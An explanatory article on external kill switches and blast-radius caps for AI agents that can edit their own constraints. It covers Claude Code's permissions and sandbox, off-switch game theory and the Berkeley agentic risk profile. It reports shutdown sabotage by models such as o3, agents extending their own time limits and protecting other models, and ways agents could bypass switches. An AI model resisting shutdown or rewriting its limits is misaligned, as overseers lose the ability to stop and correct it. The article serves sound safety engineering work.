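# External kill switches and blast-radius caps for AI agents that can change their own constraints

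## What kill switches and blast-radius caps do, and why it matters who can edit the rules

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it takes actions as well as producing text. Companies use agents to write software, manage files and operate online accounts, and they set constraints on them. A constraint is any rule that limits what an agent may do, such as a ban on deleting a database or a daily spending limit. Two further controls matter when ordinary constraints fail. A kill switch halts the agent's activity, on command or when a trigger goes off. A blast-radius cap puts an enforced upper limit on the harm the agent can do in the meantime. ("Blast radius" is the engineers' term for the most harm an agent could do with the access it holds.)

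Emergency switches and access limits are much older than AI. AI agents are harder to constrain with them because agents can edit files and write code, and most of the rules that govern agents are files and code. An agent may therefore be able to change, disable or replace its own rules, which engineers can call constraint modification. The usefulness of a kill switch or cap depends largely on whether the agent can do the same to it.

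### How a coding agent works

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a convenient example because Anthropic documents its controls in detail. When a user describes a task in ordinary language, the model outputs a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or run a command. A program on the user's computer carries out the request and returns the result, and the model bases its next request on that result. For the task "fix the failing tests", Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists these steps: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. This loop can continue for dozens of actions, and one of the tools starts sub-agents, additional agents that each do part of the task.

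A model without tools only produces text, so what it can affect depends on what the surrounding program can access. Claude Code works by default in the folder where the user started it, but its terminal tool can run any command that the user could run, including commands that use credentials such as keys, tokens and login sessions. The University of Vermont warns that Claude Code comes with no file restrictions configured, so a command it runs can reach protected university data or authentication keys on the computer. Credentials need particular care because they let the agent act on other systems. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it so that the user can restore it, but Anthropic offers no such undo for actions on remote databases and services.

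### Five places to put the same rule

Suppose a company wants Claude Code to write and save code but never to run `git push`, the command that sends changes from a programmer's computer to a shared server. It could put that rule in the model's training, in its prompt, in a settings file, in the agent's own program, or in a separate system. Different people can edit each of these, and in some cases the agent can too.

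Only the developer can change a model's training. Anthropic could train the model not to publish code that nobody asked it to publish, and an agent working on a laptop could not undo that training, because the model runs on a provider's servers and the laptop only exchanges text with it. But training produces only a tendency, which may fail in situations the training did not cover. The same is true of corrigibility, an agent's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down.

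The prompt is everything the model takes in during a session. The user can type "never push" into it, or put the sentence into CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code loads every session. Colleagues who share the project can edit that file, and so can the agent if it has permission to edit the project. The agent also writes notes to a memory file, and Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it at the start of each session. When a conversation grows long, Claude Code condenses it, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may get lost. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* states that instructions like these shape what the model tries to do but "don't change what Claude Code allows."

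A Claude Code settings file lists commands under three headings (deny, ask and allow), and the surrounding program checks each command the model requests against those lists before running it. It checks the deny rules first, so a denied command stays denied even if a broader rule would allow it. One of Anthropic's sample files permits `git commit` and blocks `git push`. Users can edit their personal versions of the file, and the team can edit a shared version stored with the project. The surrounding program also writes to the file, saving a new permission when a user answers a prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again".

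A coding agent's main job is editing files, and the list of commands it is permitted to run is stored in a file. According to Anthropic, Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits, including edits to permissions, to the running session without a restart. This makes it easy for a person to adjust a rule, but if the agent can also write to the file, the list restrains it only as long as the agent doesn't change it. A rule can then disappear without any malfunction, because the program enforces whatever list is currently in the file.

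When its experiments ran too long, the research agent in *The AI Scientist* (2024) sometimes tried to extend the time limit its developers had set, a finding repeated in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026). In 2026, agents exceeded their limits in real systems, including those of the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

Anthropic's own remedy is part of the agent's program. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists "protected paths", a set of files and folders that includes Claude Code's configuration. When the agent tries to write to one of them, the program may ask the user or send the request to a classifier, a second model that reviews actions, depending on the mode of operation. A permission in the settings file cannot approve such a write in advance, because the program runs this check before it consults those permissions. An optional setting makes the built-in editing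 tools refuse every write to a settings file in any mode.

Anthropic writes this check and ships it with the program, so changing it takes more than editing a list. But the user can choose a mode that skips it, which Anthropic recommends only inside an isolated environment. The program also runs on the same computer as the agent's commands and, in an ordinary installation, under the same user account, so it is only partly separate from the agent. Anthropic says that rules on reading and editing files cover the built-in tools and the file commands the program recognises, but not a script that opens files itself. For such scripts, it refers users to operating-system controls.

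An operating system can run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and everything they start. By default, they can write only to the working folder, and a proxy server outside the sandbox handles their network traffic. Claude Code's own check examines a command's text before it runs, while the operating system restricts the running process, so the boundary "holds regardless of what the model chose to run", according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*.

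Credentials can also be kept outside the agent's reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the web version of Claude Code does this. The agent holds only a limited credential, which a separate proxy accepts. The proxy checks each request, for example to confirm that the agent is pushing to the one branch the user configured, and only then attaches the real key and forwards the request to GitHub, the code-hosting service. An agent that rewrote every file it could reach would still not have the real key. The company in the example could enforce its rule at such a proxy.

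A kill switch or blast-radius cap is external if the agent cannot write to its code, settings or keys and it works without the agent's cooperation. Running it in a separate process is not enough. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, takes its boundaries from settings files, so it matters who can write to those files. Organisations can control these settings by deploying their own policy. In Anthropic's *Managed settings*, the organisation's values override those of users and projects, except for a few security settings where a stricter user or project value still applies. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* covers another coding agent, CoCo, whose policy is in a system-owned file that users cannot modify. An agent running with an ordinary user's rights should not be able to modify it either.

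Even so, a developer can sometimes add exceptions to the organisation's policy, because Claude Code generally merges the entries from every level when a setting is a list. Administrators can lock the lists of readable folders and permitted network addresses, but not the list of commands that run outside the sandbox.

Controls also differ in what happens when they break. A fail-closed control blocks the action if it cannot work. By default, if Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, the program instead shows a warning and runs the commands without it. The classifier's server-side version is closer to fail-closed. If the server is reviewing a session but returns no verdict on an action, the program denies that action.

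### What the cap does and what the switch does

A cap can limit access, rate, spending or time. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, arrange several such limits as nested layers, each constraining the one inside it: a sandbox around the process, file isolation, network restrictions, limits on how often the agent may call outside services, and a budget. Their stated aim is to limit the damage from any single action, but they also want to catch actions that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Access limits mainly serve the first aim. The second requires counting across actions, as rate limits and budgets do.

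Some arithmetic shows how the cap and the switch share the work. For harm that builds up steadily, the loss without a cap is roughly

loss = rate of harm × (detection time + time to decide + stop time).

Detection time runs from the start of the harmful activity until a person or a monitor notices it. Stop time runs from the decision to stop the agent until its last action takes effect. For example, a faulty agent might buy $50 of computing every minute. If someone notices after three hours, decides at once to stop it and needs two minutes to do so, the loss is 182 × $50, or $9,100. An instant kill switch would save only $100 of that, because the agent would have spent the other $9,000 before anyone noticed. A cap of $500 a day would have ended that day's purchases after ten minutes.

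The cap does not stop the agent. If nobody intervened, the same agent would spend another $500 the next day and $3,500 over a week. The cap therefore limits the loss until someone uses the switch to end the activity.

A single command can delete a database or send a password to a stranger before a kill switch can act and without exceeding even a small budget. The only useful cap on this kind of harm is one on access, which keeps the database or the password out of the agent's reach. But tighter containment also reduces what the agent can do. An agent that may never push code, for example, cannot publish an urgent repair at night. Huang and Zhou note this tradeoff and regard finding the tightest sandbox that still permits the task as the designer's central challenge.

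Stopping an agent has complications, some of which are visible in Claude Code's ordinary controls. According to Anthropic, pressing the Escape key cancels the running tool call and makes the agent wait. Typing a correction without pressing Escape leaves the agent running, and the model receives the message once the current tool calls have finished. Escape acts on the program, so unlike a typed message, it doesn't depend on how the model responds. Even Escape may come too late for an in-flight action, which is one already sent to another system. For example, halting the agent does not recall a payment request that has reached the bank.

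Both controls have precedents in ordinary engineering. The emergency stop on a factory machine halts its motion as fast as possible, even at the risk of damaging the machine. Engineers use it alongside fixed guards that keep hands away from the blade, because a person has to notice the danger before pressing the stop. A dead man's switch doesn't need to be pressed; on a train, it applies the brakes when the driver lets go of the handle. The blast-radius cap draws on the fixed guards and on least privilege, the computer-security principle of giving each program only the access its task requires.

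### Why the control need not know the cause

An agent can overstep a limit for different reasons. It might deliberately resist correction or shutdown. It might treat the limit as just another obstacle to finishing its task, which seems to best describe the AI Scientist's attempts to get around its time limit. An outsider might be steering it through prompt injection, planting text in a web page or document so that the model treats it as an instruction. Or the agent might make a mistake, as when the AI Scientist saved its progress at every step and used nearly a terabyte of storage. In another run, it launched so many copies of its own program that a person had to intervene.

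Bugs, attacks and an agent's own intentions are hard to tell apart from the outside, particularly while they are happening. Some controls still depend on judging the cause. Claude Code's classifier looks for actions that go beyond the user's request or that appear to stem from hostile content, and Anthropic cautions that this mode "does not guarantee safety". A storage quota requires no such judgement because it blocks storage above the limit whatever the cause. Withholding a credential also works the same way in all three cases. Anthropic makes a related argument about prompt injection when it recommends isolating both files and network. Without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out login keys, and without file isolation, it could escape the sandbox and reach the network. The argument depends only on what the agent can reach, however it was compromised.

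The cause still affects how strong the control has to be. A mistake hits a gap in the boundary only by accident, but an attacker, or an agent trying to stay switched on, may search for one. A sandbox that has contained a thousand errors may therefore still fail against deliberate resistance. The cause also matters when somebody has to decide whether the agent can safely be restarted after a stop. Correcting a faulty script may be enough after a bug, but it would do little about a model that had been trying to avoid shutdown.

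## The off-switch game: when an agent has reason to leave its switch alone

An agent can have reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, because almost any goal is harder to reach after the agent is switched off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues set out the research problem of building agents that don't avoid shutdown, which they called corrigible. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists their conditions. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

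Soares and colleagues tried adjusting the agent's goal, but at best this made the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Russell and three co-authors then looked for conditions under which an agent would gain by leaving the switch alone.

### The game and its main result

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a human and a robot that can take a single action. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. Let U be the value of the action to the human, with zero as the value of doing nothing. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the switch. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U under the robot's beliefs. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting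 for the human to allow it or press the switch.

A perfectly rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Deferring therefore yields U or zero, whichever is larger. Without deferring, the robot has to choose between acting and switching off on the basis of the average alone. The gain from deferring is the difference:

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

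The gain is never negative. In every case, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and zero, so its average, the first term, is at least the larger of E[U] and zero, which is what the robot would otherwise expect to get. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, the gain is strictly above zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision worse on average. Here the information is the human's choice, which reveals whether U is positive.

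Suppose a coding agent is considering deleting an old folder. It estimates a 0.6 probability that the deletion is worth +10 to the user and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring to the user, who would veto a harmful deletion, is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The difference of 4 is the average harm that the veto prevents.

### When the human makes mistakes

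Now suppose the user makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the deletion is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e. At e = 0.4 this equals 2, the same as acting without asking. Above that error rate, the agent does better by acting without asking.

The threshold of 0.4 equals the agent's own chance of being wrong. More generally, with these payoffs, an agent that gives the good outcome a probability p above one half defers only while the user's error rate e is below 1 − p. The table shows the results for a user who errs one time in ten.

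| Agent's confidence that U is +10 | Value of acting | Value of deferring (e = 0.1) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | defer |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | defer |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 | equal |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | act |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | act |

An agent certain that U is +10 gains nothing by deferring to the user, and does worse by deferring if the user can err. An agent that is wrongly certain bypasses the user just as readily as one that is right, because the calculation uses only the agent's own estimate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one ineffective, so a designer can't just make the agent as uncertain as possible. In their simulations, excess uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

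"The Off-Switch Game" assumes that the human errs mostly when little is at stake, rather than at a fixed rate. The trade-off is the same under both assumptions. The robot defers more when it is more uncertain and when the human's choices track U more closely, and it defers less as its average estimate of U moves away from zero. Deferring is sometimes wrong. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

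The result also depends on how the robot interprets the switch. If it models a press as a random event, like a lightning strike, deferring is never better than the better of acting and switching itself off. The game also has only one round, in which the human is the only source of information about U. "The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

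### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

The robot in this game can disable its switch but cannot change itself. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied agents that can change themselves. In their model, every action also selects either the agent's next policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its next utility function (the score it gives to outcomes). They deliberately overstate this ability by letting the agent make any change at any time. Whether the agent has reason to change itself depends on which utility function it uses to evaluate the future and whether it foresees how the change will affect its behaviour.

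Their example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug. Typing a certain command instead of a move replaces the agent's utility function with one that gives every outcome the maximum score.

- A "hedonistic" agent rates the future by whatever utility function it will have then. It makes the change, because every future then scores perfectly. In the worst case it afterwards pursues only its own survival, and people may find it hard to stop.
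- An "ignorant" agent rates the future by its present utility function but predicts its behaviour as if the change had no effect. It is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, and it predicts correctly that its altered self would play worse chess. It leaves the utility function alone.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its original utility function, any policy it later adopts will do equally well by that function in the situations it actually meets. The agent therefore won't undermine its original goal by modifying itself, but it will also resist designers who wrote the wrong utility function and want to replace it, because the replacement scores worse by its current function. For the same reason, an agent whose utility function is supposed to change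 as it learns what people value has reason to modify itself so that it no longer learns.

The theorem covers only the agent's own goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic chess agent might still alter the chess program so that it gives rewards without a win. A spending limit in a settings file is just as vulnerable because it is not part of the goal. If the agent foresees that it could achieve more without the limit, it has a reason to remove it.

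### Agents that learn from being stopped

An agent may also learn during training to avoid its switch. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and each interruption affects what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes is the more important job, but the interruptions lower its average reward to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

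Their remedy is to treat an interruption as something imposed on the agent's behaviour from outside the task. They call an agent safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, it still learns to act as though none would ever happen again. Some standard algorithms already do this. Q-learning estimates the value of each action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next, so a forced shutdown does not lower its estimate for going outside. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the agent actually took next, forced or not, so it learns to avoid the rain. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes one where an agent can step on a button that disables its interruption. The paper groups policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train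 language models, with unmodified Sarsa as not safely interruptible.

The guarantee holds only in the limit of unending learning, and only if the agent keeps exploring, which constant interruption would prevent. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some presses of the button fail, with a failure rate that shrinks towards zero over time. Under one schedule they prove sufficient, a press at step t fails with probability c/log(t), where c is a constant no greater than 1. With c at its maximum, a press at step one million would still have about a 7% chance of failing. A smaller constant reduces that chance, and an operator could press again at the next step, but a kill switch designed to fail sometimes is a questionable safeguard in an emergency.

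The theorem is about what the agent learns from interruptions, and interrupting the agent is the easier part. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents learning together. It also notes that a designer can make any policy interruptible, but that doing so may change what the agents learn.

### Errors in the agent's model

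The off-switch game assumes that the agent is uncertain in the right way. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens if the programmers made a mistake. In his example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. One agent in ten has a sign error in its code and values the bad version of the risky action at +54. This agent values both versions above the safe action, so it takes the risky one whatever the human recommends. The error and the bad version coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. Since the human can gain at most 2, the expected value is negative.

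Carey then lets the human order a shutdown before the loss occurs, but the faulty agent has no reason to obey. It is unsure whether it will gain 2 or 54, and it should continue in either case.

Next, Carey hard-codes the shutdown so that a human's order overrides the agent's choice. The human can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky one. Sound agents earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an expected value of 0.9. But when Carey adds a way to bypass the state in which the button works, the faulty agent takes it, and the expected value is negative again.

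Carey also tried rewarding the agent for shutting down with as much as it would have expected from continuing. In the simple version he tested, the agent accepted shutdown if avoiding the button left it slightly worse off, but avoided the button if that brought a slight benefit, such as being able to reuse the button's computing resources. Carey constructed his examples to fail, so they don't show how common such errors are. They do show that uncertainty about values does not protect against a bug in the code that represents those values, and such bugs are one reason people want an off switch.

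### An agent that knows something the human does not

An agent that shares the human's exact interests may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about deleting files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the agent knows which version its code was written for. Both versions are equally likely, and so are both kinds of code.

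| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, because it no longer misses the +3 and risks only a harmless failure.

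Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, and that it never needs to defer if the human knows nothing beyond what it knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the agent defer less, and so can letting the two exchange a limited number of messages. The user in the example is better off when the agent bypasses her, so good results here conflict with control. The result still matters for kill switches, because an agent that has read thousands of files will often know things its supervisor does not.

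### Deference without uncertainty

Two later lines of work try to get deference by other means. Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), which Thorstad sets out in detail, starts with a theorem about agents that have orderly preferences, plan ahead, and care about the button only for what results from pressing it. Such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's proposed solution, an agent with incomplete preferences that is neutral between longer and shorter runs. This agent would have no reason to spend effort changing how long it runs, and it would not need to be unsure of its goal.

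Thorstad doubts that the theorem shows shutdown to be as hard as people who cite it suppose. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something unpleasant off the pavement but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent could prefer to continue in general but prefer to stop when asked. He adds that the proposed solutions reduce performance, a "safety tax" that developers should weigh against better evidence of the danger.

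Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward can make an agent fully corrigible in every environment of a broad class, including ones where the agent can tamper with its reward. He replaces the single reward with five scores in order of priority: waiting for the human's approval, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. He weights them so that no gain on the later scores can make up for failing to wait. This agent defers however confident it is and however often the human errs, which removes the weakness in the worked example above. But it waits for approval before every action, and a coding agent may take dozens in a single task.

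Developers would also have to train a model to reproduce these scores, and the model would make errors. Nayebi bounds the probability of a violation by multiplying the size of these errors by several factors, one of which grows steeply with the length of the run. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, that factor is about 170 for 100 steps and more than 2 million for 1,000. For a long-running agent, the bound provides a meaningful guarantee only if the errors are tiny.

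Nayebi's agents pass the five scores on to their sub-agents. He shows that if an attacker overwrites those scores, no general procedure can determine for every agent whether it will ever misbehave. His proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if some other program finishes running, and no procedure can decide in general whether a program will finish. Checking a fixed number of steps is still feasible. People could also use only kinds of agent that a procedure can check, but Nayebi thinks they are unlikely to accept that restriction. He opts instead for statistical guarantees and layers of detection and response. His impossibility result concerns prediction, which neither a kill switch nor a blast-radius cap requires.

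### What this means for the design of a switch

In the off-switch game, an agent's reason to defer depends on the agent being unsure of its goals, the human seldom making mistakes, the model being sound, and the agent having little private knowledge. An operator can confirm few of these conditions by looking at a running agent, and the last becomes less likely as agents become more capable. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that agents in practice mostly treat their goals as settled, in which case the argument for deference fails. It also reports a rival view from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that training which rewards deference could make corrigibility stable. Language models contain no explicit U to inspect, so their responses to stop signals must be measured, which the section on KILLBENCH covers.

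This is the argument for a switch that works whatever the agent's incentives are. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that works even if the programmers made large mistakes elsewhere, ideally with code that people can rigorously verify. Such a module can run in a separate process, as the Unfireable Safety Kernel does.

The counter-argument is that an external switch doesn't change the agent's incentives. An agent that is certain U is +10 still expects to lose 10e by deferring, wherever the switch is. Moving the switch out of its reach removes one way of avoiding that loss, but the agent still has reason to use any other it can find, like the path around the button in Carey's example. The designers therefore have to close every route, including ones they haven't thought of, whereas an agent with an incentive to defer wouldn't be looking for them. Carey asks for both a module that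 can override the agent and an agent that has no incentive to remove the module and some small incentive to keep it.

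## The Berkeley risk profile and the objection that the agent writes the policy

Organisations that deploy agents often take their safeguards from a risk-management framework, which sets out what they should decide, record and monitor. In February 2026, Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published one for agents, the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile. Even a sharp critic of the Profile considers it the most comprehensive public framework of its kind.

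A profile adapts a general framework to one type of system. The framework here is a voluntary one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each function has numbered subcategories, most of them one sentence long. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) had already adapted the framework to general-purpose models.

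Four subcategories relate to kill switches and caps. The table compares NIST's wording with the Profile's guidance for agents, as described in Stanford Law School's March 2026 critique, *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*.

| Subcategory | NIST, for any AI system | The Profile, for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.7 and Manage 2.4 | Procedures for retiring a system safely; mechanisms and clear responsibilities for overriding or deactivating one that departs from its intended use | Automatic emergency shutdown at set thresholds, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards against circumvention |
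| Map 3.3 | A documented scope of application | A warning that an agent's scope can expand and contract with its objectives |
| Map 3.5 | Documented processes for human oversight | Checkpoints after a set time without supervision, a set number of calls to other software, or a request outside the agent's scope |

PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that Madkour and colleagues want monitoring systems to shut an agent down automatically if, for example, it accesses data outside its authorised scope. Organisations should decide by severity whether to shut it down partly or completely, and can also withdraw individual capabilities and permissions. Before restarting the agent, they should investigate the cause and decide what needs fixing.

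The Profile also grades agents by autonomy, from L0, where a person directly controls the agent, to L5, where the agent is fully autonomous and the user observes. According to PPC Land, agents at L4 and L5 need emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and permissions tied to defined roles. A separate five-level scale, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), has the same top level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarises that scale: the user directs every action at L1, shares the work at L2, advises at L3, approves specified risky steps at L4 and only monitors at L5. The L5 user can intervene only through an emergency off switch, and cannot stop the agent if that switch fails.

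### Checkpoints that come too late

The critic at Stanford Law School objects that the Profile's thresholds bring in a person only after the agent has made its important choices. An agent writing a report, for example, may search for sources, retrieve data, hand the formatting to a sub-agent and revise the result, all in one run. The critic prefers the Human Approval Gate, which requires a person's authorisation before the agent takes certain high-risk actions.

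The objection holds for thresholds based on time or number of calls. Suppose a company reviews an agent after every 100 calls, and the agent deletes a customer database on call 12. The reviewer finds out 88 calls later. If the company reviewed every 10 calls, the deletion would still happen between two reviews.

The surrounding program can hold a request outside the agent's scope until a person answers. PPC Land reports that Madkour and colleagues want organisations to check an agent's plans before it carries them out and to have a person approve any external communication, so the Profile's oversight applies before an agent acts as well as afterwards.

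The critic also claims that agents don't work in discrete steps where a checkpoint would fit. But Claude Code's surrounding program can check each tool call before running it. If agents had no such steps, an approval gate wouldn't work either.

Approval gates have their own weaknesses. Someone has to decide in advance which actions need approval, and an agent can do harm through a series of actions that each look harmless. People also stop paying attention when they have to approve too many actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists how to prevent this disengagement and meaningless approvals as an open question for L4 agents.

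### Shutdown as a single event

The critic's next objection is that the Profile treats shutdown as one event affecting one entity. An agent may already have delegated tasks to other agents, distributed keys and started parallel processes, and these can carry on after it stops. The critic therefore proposes several controls that work together:

- The Rate and Scope Limiter caps how often the agent acts, how much it spends and its blast radius, preferably before anyone needs the kill switch.
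- The Agent Kill Switch stops the agent immediately, saves its state and keeps a log that nobody can alter.
- Rollback and Quarantine reverses the agent's changes and isolates it.
- Multi-Agent Protocol Security keeps compromised instructions from spreading between agents.

Putting the limiter first makes sense because its cap can prevent far more harm than a fast kill switch when nobody notices the problem for hours. Rollback is less dependable because it cannot recall a payment.

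The contrast with the Profile is weaker than the critic suggests, because the Profile already makes shutdown more than one event by including partial shutdown, withdrawn permissions and an investigation before restart. PPC Land's account of the shutdown guidance does not mention finding an agent's sub-agents or cancelling the keys it has handed out, which supports the critic's point. But the critic's descriptions of the four controls don't mention those steps either. Both steps are a large part of stopping an agent in practice, as commercial kill switches show.

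### A scope fixed in advance

According to the critic, the Profile's autonomy levels, role-based permissions and least privilege suit a system that stays the same after deployment. But agents choose tools, request permissions and delegate tasks in ways that nobody specified beforehand. The Profile acknowledges this under Map 3.3, but the critic argues that its controls are still designed for a scope fixed in advance.

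The critic proposes two controls instead. The Safe-Action Filter allows only actions on an approved list. The Shadow-Mode Pre-Execution Check does a dry run, compares what the agent intends to do with what it is permitted to do, and blocks the action if they differ.

Someone must also define the scope of both controls. An approved list is a fixed boundary until someone changes it, and a dry run must be compared with a record of approved actions. Checking each action as it arises improves enforcement but doesn't determine what the boundary should be. A dry run can also mislead if the action depends on live data that changes before the agent acts.

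A fixed boundary is often what an organisation wants. If an agent has no credential for the payroll system, any plan to change salaries will fail, even if the agent made the plan long after deployment. The harder case is an agent that needs a new tool halfway through a legitimate task. If a person has to add the tool to the list of permitted tools, the task is delayed, but if the system adds it automatically at the agent's request, the agent is in effect writing its own policy.

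### The finding of 79 in 100

The critic notes that the Profile itself cites evidence of models sabotaging shutdown mechanisms in 79 of 100 tests. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, published the same figure for OpenAI's o3 model in May 2025, according to BGR's *ChatGPT o3 Altered Code To Prevent Itself From Being Turned Off*.

That result covers one model, in runs where the researchers had not told it to allow the shutdown. When they did, the number fell to 7 in 100. With the same instruction, two other OpenAI models, codex-mini and o4-mini, prevented shutdown 12 times and once, respectively. Without the instruction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to prevent shutdown in 3 of 100 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9, and neither tried when told to allow it. So 79 in 100 is a poor estimate of how models in general behave.

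In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, including newer ones such as GPT-5 and Grok 4. Some models subverted shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. The rate varied greatly between models and with the wording of the instruction. Models were also less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This is inconvenient for companies because developers put standing instructions in the system prompt, which makes it a natural place for such a rule.

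Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on tasks that would shut down another model (covered in tportal's *AI agenti nisu neutralni*, April 2026). All seven often protected the other model instead of completing the task. This test was different from Palisade's, and neither study covers models released in the second half of 2026.

In the experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, the shutdown mechanism was part of the model's environment, and the model could interfere with it. The results are therefore good evidence against relying on a switch within the agent's reach, even if the agent is told to leave it alone. They don't show how often an agent would defeat an external switch.

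### Who can edit the controls

According to PPC Land, the Profile requires organisations to have safeguards that prevent agents from circumventing shutdown, but it does not specify a method. One company might run its switch on a separate machine, under an account the agent cannot use. Another might only add a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to accept shutdown, and claim to have met the same requirement. In Palisade's tests of o3, such an instruction still failed 7 times in 100.

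Other parts of the Profile come closer to external control. Where operators cannot see enough of an agent's reasoning, Madkour and colleagues recommend treating the agent as untrusted and restricting it from outside through sandboxing, monitoring and containment. They also want evaluators to assess the protections outside the model's reasoning before those that depend on it. These recommendations would answer much of the criticism if they were applied to the kill switch, but PPC Land's account does not make that connection. The critic is right that a requirement to prevent circumvention doesn't explain how the switch would still work when an agent tries to get around it.

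The critique's title refers to a more specific problem, an agent that writes its own policy, but the text never discusses it. Madkour and colleagues warn that a scheming agent asked to help draft its own safety protocols could promote rules with loopholes it can exploit.

The critic's alternative has a similar gap. It belongs to the AI Life Cycle Core Principles, a framework the critic first published in 2023. Stanford Law School's *From Principles to Practice* describes a catalogue of 48 controls, classified by domain (such as security or governance), function (such as preventive or corrective) and the principles they serve. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* (2026) assigns the kill switch to two principles, "Human-Centered" and "Safety". Neither description covers where a control runs or who can change its settings. The critique proposes an unalterable log for the kill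 switch, which could record a failed shutdown but not prevent it.

The catalogue also lists a "Confidential Computing Environment", which usually means hardware that shields a program from other software on the same machine. Such hardware could help protect a kill switch, but the public description presents it only as a defence against attacks on the AI system. This gap applies to the catalogue as the critic described it around the time of the critique. Stanford Law School's *From List to Restatement-Like Framework* (2026) explains how the critic has since reworked the framework.

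The gap matters because every one of the proposed controls relies on something that an agent might be able to change.

| Control | What the agent must not be able to change |
|---|---|
| Human Approval Gate | The list of actions that need approval, and the record of approvals |
| Safe-Action Filter | The list of permitted actions |
| Shadow-Mode Pre-Execution Check | The record of approved actions used for comparison |
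| Rate and Scope Limiter | The limits, and the count of what the agent has used |
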